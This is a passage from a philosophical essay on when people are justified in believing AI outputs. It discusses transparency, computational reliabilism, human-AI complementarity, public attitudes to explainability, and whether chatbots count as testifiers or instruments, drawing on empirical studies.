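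Supporters of transparency hope that a partial view of the inner workings will do. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, who rejects the view, defines it roughly as follows. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if:

- someone or something has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it
- she has reasons to believe that the algorithm really took that path

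Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. It picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug, and produced a graph of the relationships behind this choice. The graph showed that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. It also showed why several similar drugs looked less effective or less safe. On the transparency view, the graph is what justifies the researchers' belief that baricitinib is a good candidate.

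A well-known medical case shows why people want to understand how an AI system reaches its predictions. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a neural network that predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Doctors thought this must be wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals were probably already giving these patients more intensive care. The prediction could therefore be accurate about past patients and still be a terrible reason to send a new patient with asthma home.

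The transparency view faces two main objections. The first is that the explanation of an opaque system usually comes from another algorithm, which may be just as opaque, so the user now has two systems to assess. The second is that knowing how a system reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is true. The graph shows how BenevolentAI arrived at baricitinib, but researchers need trials to find out whether the drug helps patients.

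The philosopher Alex John London goes further, arguing that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and London thinks patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism to explain how people can be justified in believing the results of a process that nobody can check step by step. They first applied it to computer simulations. In their view, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to give trustworthy results. They borrow an example from Goldman. An unreliable espresso machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next is likely to be good too.

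If nobody can see inside the system, the evidence that it is reliable has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- **Verification and validation:** checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis:** comparisons of different models to see whether they give the same result. For example, one team compared two differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
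- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** the record of which methods have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the subject and the software. The two philosophers consider this fairly weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán and Formanek also add a requirement that ordinary reliabilism lacks. Goldman holds that a reliable process justifies a belief even if nobody has any reason to think the process reliable, which is why the case of Norman the clairvoyant is awkward for him. Durán and Formanek agree that a person can gain knowledge from a reliable simulation without first proving it reliable. But they require a researcher who says that a particular test shows a simulation to be reliable to give reasons for trusting the test. Those reasons may need support in turn, and they say they cannot answer where this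 chain of reasons ends.

In 2026 Durán extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator":

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well developers build, test and maintain the system | Low error rates on data the system has not seen before |
| Scientific practice | Whether the system's concepts and methods fit what experts know about the subject | Whether a category such as "high risk" means what doctors mean by it |
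| Social assessment | How scientists and the public debate, test and accept or reject the system | Other teams' attempts to replicate its results |

Indicators can also count against a system. The software of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. Its developers had not tested it thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine's operators had not learned how to respond to them.

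Durán does not say how much each indicator should count or what to do when they conflict. The theory therefore gives a clear verdict when all the indicators agree, but not when a system has, say, excellent test results and no support from experts.

### A classifier with impressive accuracy

Durán's main example of such a conflict is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police.

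The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score is the probability that the network would rate a random face from the criminal group as more criminal than a random face from the other group, though Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

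Durán argues that Wu and Zhang were still not justified in believing that anyone is a criminal on the basis of the network's output. The network performed well technically but failed on scientific practice. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network used only facial features, such as the distance between the eyes. Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped, because showing which features led to a classification would only repeat how the network had produced it. Durán concedes that a supporter of transparency could reply that an explanation would show the network had ignored everything relevant to crime.

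The example does not clearly show that accuracy is insufficient, because the network may have been accurate only on Wu and Zhang's photographs. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of people in both the criminal and non-criminal groups. About 39% of the photographs were of people in the criminal group, so its "criminal" labels would be right about 92% of the time. In a town where one person in 20 has a conviction, those labels would be right only half the time. Durán also doubts that the network would do as well on larger and more diverse sets of photographs. A simple reliabilist can therefore reject the network's outputs without mentioning the meaning of "criminal".

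A harder case would be a network whose label was right 95% of the time everywhere, although nobody could explain why faces should reveal criminal convictions. A simple reliabilist would have to accept that a person who believed its outputs was justified, at least in believing that someone had a conviction. Whether Durán must agree depends on what role the indicators play. If they are only evidence of reliability, a long enough record of success could outweigh the lack of a scientific explanation. If they are part of what makes a system reliable, no record of success could outweigh that lack, and computational reliabilism would require some understanding of the subject, though not of the code. Durán avoids taking a firm position on this.

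### Explaining the institution

Theunissen and Browning accept computational reliabilism as good practice for developers but think it pays too little attention to what happens after a system is deployed. Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. In testing it was about 90% accurate, roughly as good as a human, but the test images were sharp, well lit and perfectly centred. Many images taken in clinics were not, and the system read them much less accurately or not at all. It became a burden to the nurses who had to use it.

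Theunissen and Browning argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation" of an AI system. This covers what the designers wanted the system to do, which data they used, how medical staff contributed, and who will monitor its accuracy and correct its failures. For example, a doctor who knows that developers trained a skin cancer detector mainly on light-skinned patients knows when to doubt its results, even if she doesn't know how it classified a particular mole.

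Some writers compare accuracy scores to the consent form that a patient signs before surgery. The form reassures patients because they already trust medicine, with its long training, licensing and codes of conduct, but it would not create that trust if they lacked it. Similarly, a score of 90% does little to reassure a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who measured it.

This kind of explanation should appeal to both reliabilists and internalists. It helps show in which cases the system is reliable and gives the doctor reasons she can understand and use. But a developer has an interest in describing its work favourably, so an institutional explanation is only as good as the outside checks on it.

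### The user as part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, support computational reliabilism but think it needs three changes. Their main example is KIARA, a project to develop robots that explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory, and map the radiation there for a police officer.

They first object that Durán and Formanek assess the wrong process. A computer's output becomes a belief only once the officer has read, interpreted and accepted it, and these steps can go wrong even if the robot works properly. If the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The radiation map is designed for solid sources, and an officer who does not know this may wrongly believe that a laboratory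 with a contaminated spill is safe. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another.

If this is right, experiments on users are essential to reliabilism, because they measure part of the process that is supposed to justify the belief. The rate that matters is:

reliability of the user's beliefs = true answers she accepts ÷ all answers she accepts

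A benchmark score cannot give this figure. In Bean and colleagues' study, for example, language models alone did far better on the medical scenarios than people using them. But if Marta rejects a larger share of the chatbot's wrong answers than of its right ones, her beliefs will be more reliable than its answers.

The second objection is that computational reliabilism does not say how reliable a system must be. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. They cite a standard philosophical example in which a person goes to make a deposit on Friday, sees long queues at the bank and decides to come back on Saturday, because she remembers that it opens then. If little depends on the deposit, most people would say that she knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, many would say that she doesn't know until she has checked. By the same reasoning,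 a chatbot that is right 90% of the time might justify Marta in believing what it says about a film, but not in believing it when it says she has no blood clot.

Many philosophers reject this and say the stakes affect only what a person should do. On their view, Marta's two beliefs could be equally justified, but she should still have a scan before acting on the second. The disagreement hardly changes the advice she should get, but it affects whether an experiment can use a single threshold for all tasks.

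The third objection is that ordinary users cannot assess the evidence for a system's reliability. Marta can't judge whether a company validated its software properly. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to test systems together with the people who will use them, and to check that users get proper training. Certifiers would need a list of the main design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. So certifiers still need some transparency, even if not every user does.

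### Is the relevant rate 95%, 60% or 70.5%?

Including the user does not solve the generality problem, because it leaves open which of her uses to count. Suppose that a chatbot answers 95% of routine medical questions correctly and 60% of hard ones, and that 70% of Marta's questions are hard. If she believes every answer, the share of her beliefs that are true is:

(30% × 95%) + (70% × 60%) = 70.5%

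She now asks a hard question and believes the answer. Whether a reliabilist should call her belief justified depends on which accuracy rate applies. If the threshold is 65%, for example, the belief passes at 70.5% and fails at 60%. The developer may advertise a third rate, which would be 88% if 80% of its test questions were routine.

One solution is to define the process by what Marta's belief responds to. If she believes answers to routine and hard questions alike, she is using a single process, and its reliability is 70.5%. But suppose her neighbour asks the same question, reads the same answer and believes it just as readily, while only 10% of his questions are hard, so his process is 91.5% reliable. If justification requires 80% reliability, his belief would be justified and hers would not, which is odd because they differ only in the other questions they have asked.

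Another solution is to divide the questions wherever the chatbot's accuracy changes. The relevant rate is then 60% for both of them, because the question is hard. But the chatbot may do better on hard questions about legs than on other hard questions, and better still on those that mention a flight. If we keep dividing, we end up with this one question, on which the chatbot's accuracy is either 100% or 0%, and being justified becomes the same as being right. Durán's requirement that a system be reliable over "an appropriate range of cases" does not specify where to stop dividing.

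The most useful compromise is probably to use the accuracy rate for the narrowest group of questions that the person can recognize and act on. If Marta can tell that her question is hard, the relevant rate is 60%, and she should be more cautious than usual. Otherwise, it is 70.5%. A strict reliabilist may object that this borrows from internalism by making the rate depend on what she can notice. A clinic deciding whether to offer the chatbot to patients like Marta should use 70.5% in either case, because it has to consider all their questions together.

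If Marta can recognise hard questions, she can also do something about them. The table assumes that she accepts every routine answer.

| What she does with answers to hard questions | Answers accepted out of 100 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of them | 100 | 70.5% |
| Accepts half, at random | 65 | 76% |
| Accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones | 75 | 83% |
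| Accepts none | 30 | 95% |

Her beliefs become more reliable as she gets more selective, but in the last row 70 of her questions go unanswered. Experiments can show which row describes real users. The evidence so far is not encouraging. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people's sense of which questions were hard for the chatbot led them to reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

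Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, avoid overall rates by testing one recommendation at a time. Their method puts variations of a question to a language model and records when its recommendation changes:

- First, it repeats the same question.
- Next, it changes details that should not matter, such as the order of the options.
- It then makes the situation more specific.
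- Finally, it moves to a broader or related situation.

A recommendation that changes at either of the first two steps gets the lowest of four grades, and one that stays the same at every step gets the highest. The researchers tested the method on choices between two options. People tended to agree more on recommendations with higher grades, and this association was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

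This method gives users information about the answer they received, even when nobody knows the correct one. But a model can be consistently wrong, and people can agree on a mistake. A reliabilist would therefore care about a high grade only if recommendations with high grades were right more often on questions whose answers can be checked.

### When a person and an AI do better together

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they make fewer errors together than either would alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, express this as:

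team's error < the smaller of (person's error, AI's error)

In the earlier example, the AI alone was right in 80 of the 100 cases, so Marta and the AI together would have to be right in more than 80.

Complementarity has been rare in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The same team updated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026). The table gives average differences, measured in standard deviations.

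| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people on average, but a person and an AI together still do worse than the better of the two would do alone. The update's estimate of this loss has a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown since 2024. It is also based on only 171 effect sizes, compared with 1,955 for the estimate of the gain, because few studies measured how well the AI did alone.

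Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that collaboration worked better when the person was initially more accurate than the AI, and often reduced performance when the AI was more accurate. Losses were typical when people made decisions or predictions, while results were better when they created content such as text or images.

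Some recent findings are more positive. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies from the 2024 analysis and found that explanations were associated with gains when participants learned whether they had been right, and with losses when they received no such feedback. The studies may have differed in other ways too, so the paper recommends experiments that vary feedback directly.

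Ferrario and colleagues propose that past complementarity is evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable process. This evidence is meant for someone who depends on the result, such as a patient whose dermatologist uses AI. The patient can't tell whether the dermatologist and the AI are right about her mole. But if the clinic's records show that they regularly do better together than either does alone, she has some reason to believe their diagnosis. Such a record suggests that each corrects some of the other's mistakes.

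They do not claim that complementarity is either necessary or sufficient for reliability. Nobody can improve on a perfect AI, but a person who always follows one will always be right. A person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve complementarity if they are right 40% of the time together, but they are still wrong too often to be believed.

Complementarity may also cost more than it is worth, so Ferrario and colleagues subtract the cost:

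net gain = (smaller of the two separate errors − team's error) − (λ × cost)

Here λ is the smallest improvement that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose Marta's error rate is 40%, the AI's is 20% and theirs together is 15%, which is 5 percentage points lower than the AI's alone. If working together takes two extra minutes per case and the clinic wants at least 3 points per minute, the net gain is 5 − 6 = −1 point, so the clinic would do better to let the AI decide alone. The paper gives the example of a forensic examiner who uses software to compare voices. She and the software usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy, but she has to document every extra check for the courts.

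The proposal adds little, because anyone who can establish complementarity already knows the team's error rate, which is much more direct evidence of reliability. If a patient knows that the dermatologist and the AI together are right in 96% of cases, learning that this is better than either alone hardly changes how likely her diagnosis is to be right. Complementarity is more useful for deciding whether to keep the dermatologist involved. It may also suggest that the dermatologist will catch some errors if an update makes the AI worse, although this would need testing. The disappointing averages in the meta-analyses show that many people would form more reliable beliefs by following either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more accurate. For the same reason, they do not show that people who use AI form unreliable beliefs.

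### What the public prefers

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In the first, 170 people read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In later studies, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines.

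Participants then used a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability. At one end was an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and at the other was the reverse. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high, even though those were also the situations in which people most wanted explanations.

However, the preference was fairly weak. In the larger of the two slider studies (1,344 participants), the average position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. This is surprising, since an AI that is not at all accurate would be useless no matter how well anyone could explain it. Many participants may have used the slider to ask for some accuracy and some explainability.

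van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much more time to think. In 2019 they held two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question. The jurors then chose between three systems in four scenarios. System A was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions. System B matched the experts and gave partial explanations. System C was better than the experts and gave none.

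| Scenario | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors said that accuracy saved lives and kept donated kidneys from being wasted. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came out in. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted rejected applicants and offenders to learn how to improve, and wanted people to be able to find and correct bias. van der Veer and colleagues caution that the witnesses also differed between scenarios. Those in the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those in the other two included recruiters and criminal justice experts.

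Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, found a similar but much smaller difference. They asked 468 people to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.7 to 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring, lending or criminal justice. But the context and the other factors the researchers varied together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. Across all four contexts, people chose each system about a third of the time.

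People generally inclined to trust AI tended to choose accuracy, while those who liked exploring technology tended to choose transparency. Describing a system as 95% accurate or as wrong 5% of the time made no measurable difference to which system people chose, but Hunsicker and colleagues found that people trusted their chosen system more when they read its accuracy rate than when they read its error rate.

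### Does the preference support the theory?

These results suggest that many people would accept a medical system that has a good record but gives no explanations. This matters to hospitals and regulators, but it is only weak evidence for computational reliabilism.

Popular opinion matters to reliabilism because Goldman wanted the theory to capture the standards by which people already judge beliefs. If people consistently refused to call a belief justified without an explanation, that would count against the theory. But these studies asked which system an organisation should use, or how important explanations are. A juror who votes for the most accurate way of matching kidneys may want fewer transplants to fail, and may have no opinion about what justifies a doctor in believing that a match is good.

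The votes for transparency are no better evidence against the theory. Jurors who wanted explanations for job applicants mostly cared about fairness and giving people a chance to improve. Someone could believe that a hiring system's predictions are very reliable and still think that rejected applicants deserve an explanation.

The studies also can't distinguish reliabilism from internalism, because the researchers told participants how accurate each system was, and under both theories a belief can be justified when the believer knows that its source is reliable. The participants' answers are at most evidence against the transparency view, which holds that accuracy isn't enough without an explanation of how the system works. To separate reliabilism from internalism, researchers would have to describe users who know nothing about a system's accuracy, vary whether the system is reliable, and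 ask participants whether each user's belief is reasonable.

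## Do people treat AI as a speaker or as an instrument?

A person who knows nothing about a chatbot's accuracy might be justified in believing it if it counts as a speaker, but probably not if it counts as an instrument. Standard philosophical theories imply that chatbots are not speakers. Experiments suggest that people credit chatbots with some of a speaker's qualities, but follow a chatbot's advice mainly when they think it is intelligent.

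### Believing people and believing thermometers

Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing testimony, meaning what someone else tells her. Anti-reductionists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, think she may believe a speaker unless she has a reason for doubt. On this view, a tourist who asks a stranger the way to the station doesn't need to know how good the stranger's past directions have been. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as the tourist's experience that local people usually know the way.

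The main argument for believing speakers by default is that people, especially children, learn far more from others than they could check. The main argument against it is that speakers lie and make mistakes, so believing them without evidence looks gullible.

Instruments get no such default. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out the philosopher Ernest Sosa's two conditions for a justified belief based on an instrument:

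- The instrument must actually be reliable in the situation.
- The user must have some real basis for assuming that it is, such as seeing it give good results repeatedly or hearing from others that it works.

A reliabilist would insist on the first condition and an internalist on the second.

Reductionists ask for much the same evidence about speakers as about instruments, so they think Marta needs evidence of the chatbot's record whether it is a speaker or an instrument. The classification matters only if the default view is right. Even then, the default may not help her for long, because she already has a reason for doubt if she has heard that chatbots sometimes invent facts.

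### Can a chatbot testify?

In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions that lead most theories of testimony to exclude machines. A speaker must intend to convey something, be open to judgment as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone others can trust and not merely rely on. Sanford Goldberg, for example, points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can have good grounds for believing them.

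Freiman agrees that chatbots have no intentions and cannot be responsible. But people do learn things from them, so Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- The output states something that could be true or false, or lets the user infer it.
- An AI generates the content, and an algorithm delivers it without any other person's direct involvement.
- Receiving it feels to the user much like receiving a statement from a person.

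Marta's chatbot meets all three conditions. A phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother does not meet the second, because the content is the brother's testimony, and neither does a defibrillator that plays recorded instructions.

Freiman argues that intentions matter less than they seem to, even among humans. For example, readers learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, though she did not write them for the public. Freiman traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind an AI system but leaves open how to divide it among them.

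The new category describes what happens when people learn from chatbots, but it doesn't explain when they are justified in believing them. Under Freiman's formal definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. The definition doesn't mention reliability, so on a literal reading Marta would gain knowledge even if the chatbot had guessed.

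Holding the makers responsible also changes what the responsibility is for. A doctor who tells Marta that she has a clot is responsible for that statement. Nobody at the chatbot's developer considered her leg, so the company is responsible mainly for how well its product works in general, much as a manufacturer is responsible for its thermometers.

### Taking an answer at face value

Iizuka focuses on what the user does with a chatbot's output and sets aside what a chatbot is. A user who takes the output at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who treats it as a sign from which to infer something else regards the chatbot as an instrument.

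Someone who always sets her clock ten minutes fast sees that it reads 1:55 and knows that it is about 1:45. The clock is never right, but she can learn the time from it because its error is stable and she knows what it is. People can be sources of this kind too. Shortly before the crash of 1929, according to a famous anecdote, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks and decided to sell.

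For chatbots, Iizuka gives the example of ChatGPT often translating the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese words for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A philosopher who had noticed this could put in the right word and get a good translation even though ChatGPT was unreliable. Iizuka thinks this way of using a source suits chatbots better than people, because users can ask a chatbot the same question ten times to learn its quirks, which would be rude to do to a person, and millions of users can share what they find.

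People can learn to do this, as they did with the reversed confidence scores in *Learning to Trust*. Most of the other experiments could not have detected it, because they recorded only whether people accepted or rejected the AI's answer.

For answers taken at face value, Iizuka uses a simple formula to show how a careful user could form reliable beliefs with an unreliable chatbot. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are true, and *b* the user's filtering ability, meaning the share of true answers she accepts and also the share of false ones she rejects:

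share of accepted answers that are true = ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user filters with 90% accuracy, about 93% of the answers she accepts are true. Adam Carter has similarly defended the default view for ChatGPT by arguing that users can filter its answers.

Iizuka warned that nobody yet knew how well people filter chatbots' answers, and later experiments give some idea. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people followed 92.7% of the AI's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If 60% of a chatbot's answers were true and people filtered them this well, about 64% of the answers they accepted would be true. People probably filter better when they have feedback or more at stake, but 64% is far below 93%.

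### Why familiar checks fail

People have several ways of deciding whether to believe an unfamiliar source. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that most of them break down with chatbots:

| Check | Why it works with people | Magnus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An established source is more likely to be right than a disreputable one | A chatbot has a model of language but not of the world, so it cannot be an authority |
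| Plausible style | People who write like physicists usually know some physics | A chatbot can write like an expert about things it gets wrong |
| Plausible content | An absurd claim is a warning, and a sincere, plausible one is some evidence | An absurd claim is still a warning, but a chatbot doesn't mark the difference between asserting and guessing |
| Calibration | A source that is right about what the reader knows is often right about related matters | A chatbot may do well on one topic and badly on the next |
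| Sampling | Independent sources seldom make the same mistake | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one |

Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. It could give a good account of a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science. But when Magnus asked about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it once attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader could tell from the thesis's name that two of the three were wrong, but most errors are harder to spot.

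Current chatbots can search for and open sources, which weakens the objection that they have only words to rely on. The objection to sampling was always too strong, because agreement between AI systems is good evidence when they tend to make different mistakes. The objection to style is better supported, since people in several experiments followed fluent explanations whether the answer was right or wrong.

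Magnus argues only that anyone who believes a chatbot should be able to explain why, and doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy. The argument is also a problem for the default view, though Magnus doesn't present it as one. Believing other people by default is fairly safe because hearers often notice when a speaker hesitates, has an obvious motive to lie or doesn't know the subject. If a chatbot's errors come without such warning signs, a user who waits for a reason to doubt it may never get one.

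### Pretending that a chatbot speaks

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, tries to explain why people read a chatbot's output as meaningful and learn from it. Many theories of language imply that the output is meaningless, because the chatbot has no intention to communicate and follows no social conventions. Mallory thinks people are usually playing a game of make-believe, in which they imagine that a character has spoken, rather than being deluded.

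The best-known case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that if she had believed the program was an intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off. She may have wanted privacy, as someone who cries at a play might not want a colleague to watch.

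Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is. Mallory thinks people use calculators in a similar way. They "ask" for the sum of two numbers and treat the marks on the screen as an "answer", although the calculator intends nothing. They can trust the result because the marks reliably match the correct sums.

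On this account, Marta pretends that the chatbot has told her something, but her belief about her leg is real. The system's reliability would justify the belief, as with an instrument. Mallory leaves open which chatbots are reliable enough and what users need to know about them.

The choice between delusion and pretence is the weak point, because people may be doing neither. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes research in which people responded socially to computers while acknowledging that computers are not human. Such responses can be automatic, whereas make-believe seems to require that people have some idea they are playing. Mallory also accepts that some people are mistaken, such as those who argue with a bot online thinking it is a person.

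### Does it matter what people call it?

If people think of speakers and instruments differently, describing an AI as one or the other might change how they respond to it. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested this with 478 people. Half read a definition of "trustworthy AI" and half read a definition of "reliable AI". They then read three short scenarios about AI that helps with planning a journey, parking and steering, all of which used the word from the definition they had read.

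Labeling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no measurable difference to how much people blamed it or held it accountable, how confident they would feel about driving with it, or how much they accepted the technology overall. On a five-point scale, blame averaged 3.50 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable".

Answers did differ on two of the eight questionnaire items. People who read about trustworthy AI agreed more strongly that it would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048) and that such systems care about our well-being (p = 0.003). With eight items, one result near 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The second result is stronger, but these participants had read in the definition that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may only have been repeating it.

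Dorsch and Deroy conclude that developers lose nothing by promising reliability instead of trustworthiness. A short text may be too weak to change how someone thinks about a car, so the results don't rule out that people see a difference between reliability and trustworthiness. The study also didn't measure whether anyone believed or followed what the AI told them.

In an earlier experiment, conducted in January 2024, 199 US residents answered three obscure questions with advice from either an early version of ChatGPT or the text snippets that Google's AI picks out of websites. Initial trust averaged 5.04 out of 7 for the chatbot and 4.99 for the snippets, and people relied on both about equally. This is some evidence that the chatbot's prose did not in itself inspire extra trust. But participants didn't know which kind of system the advice came from and couldn't converse with it, so the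 experiment left out much of what makes a chatbot seem like a speaker.

### Authority without a person

Milella and Cabitza study what they call "algority", the tendency to give an algorithm the authority people would otherwise give a human expert. For *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), they surveyed 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26, between November 2022 and January 2024. They asked whether respondents would follow a navigation system or directions from the friend they were driving to see. They also asked who should try the respondents if they were falsely accused of a crime: judges, a jury, an AI, or people with an AI's help.

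People with more trust in automation were somewhat more willing to defer to AI on most questions. But the correlations were small. The largest was 0.26, so differences in trust accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in answers. Milella and Cabitza doubt that differences this small would be noticeable in practice.

People who valued human authority more were slightly less willing to let an AI judge them in the criminal case (r = −0.11), and Milella and Cabitza found no significant correlation on the other questions. This suggests that people who defer to AI are not simply extending to it the respect they have for judges or officers. The trust scale included items such as "Automated systems generally work well", which someone could also say of instruments such as thermometers. But many of the study's questions were about who should make a decision, not whom to believe.

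### Does attributing a mind to AI make people follow it?

Speakers normally have minds, so people who attribute a mind to a chatbot might be expected to believe it more readily. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, as often as people's own first answers.

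Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, some related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and others to experience, such as happiness and fear. About 57% thought it at least possible that ChatGPT was conscious, but most ratings were low.

When the advice differed from their answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, while those who credited it with more feelings switched somewhat less often. Consciousness ratings had a slight negative correlation with switching (r = −0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), so reported trust again did not match reliance.

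This result fits the idea that people follow a chatbot because they think it is competent. It does not quite mean that they treat it as an instrument, since the intelligence ratings included "knowing", "deciding" and "planning", which people do not attribute to instruments such as thermometers. The result may also depend on the task. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a capacity for emotion could matter more for advice about relationships than about populations.

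Their study measured people's existing views, so it cannot show that those views caused anyone to follow advice. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed people's views. The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch a roughly five-minute video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models (2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups). But trust in the models' outputs was higher after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31).

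A second study, with 604 people, added eight difficult factual questions and answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to accept the self-contradictory answers. Thinking of a chatbot as a mechanism may make people more alert to visible flaws.

AI might influence people more as a speaker would when they have a real conversation with it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a charitable donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic, a criticism that makes little sense for an instrument. Yet donations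 were about the same in all three groups. Since the human advisers had no effect either, the experiment does not show whether people discount what a chatbot says because it is not a person.

### Default trust without a sincere speaker

Treating a chatbot as a speaker does not make it one, nor does it justify believing the chatbot by default. Suppose people may believe others by default only because speakers are generally sincere and can be held accountable for what they say. Chatbots are not sincere, in the sense of saying what they believe, and they cannot be held accountable. On this assumption, a user who believes a chatbot by default lacks the justification she would have for believing a person.

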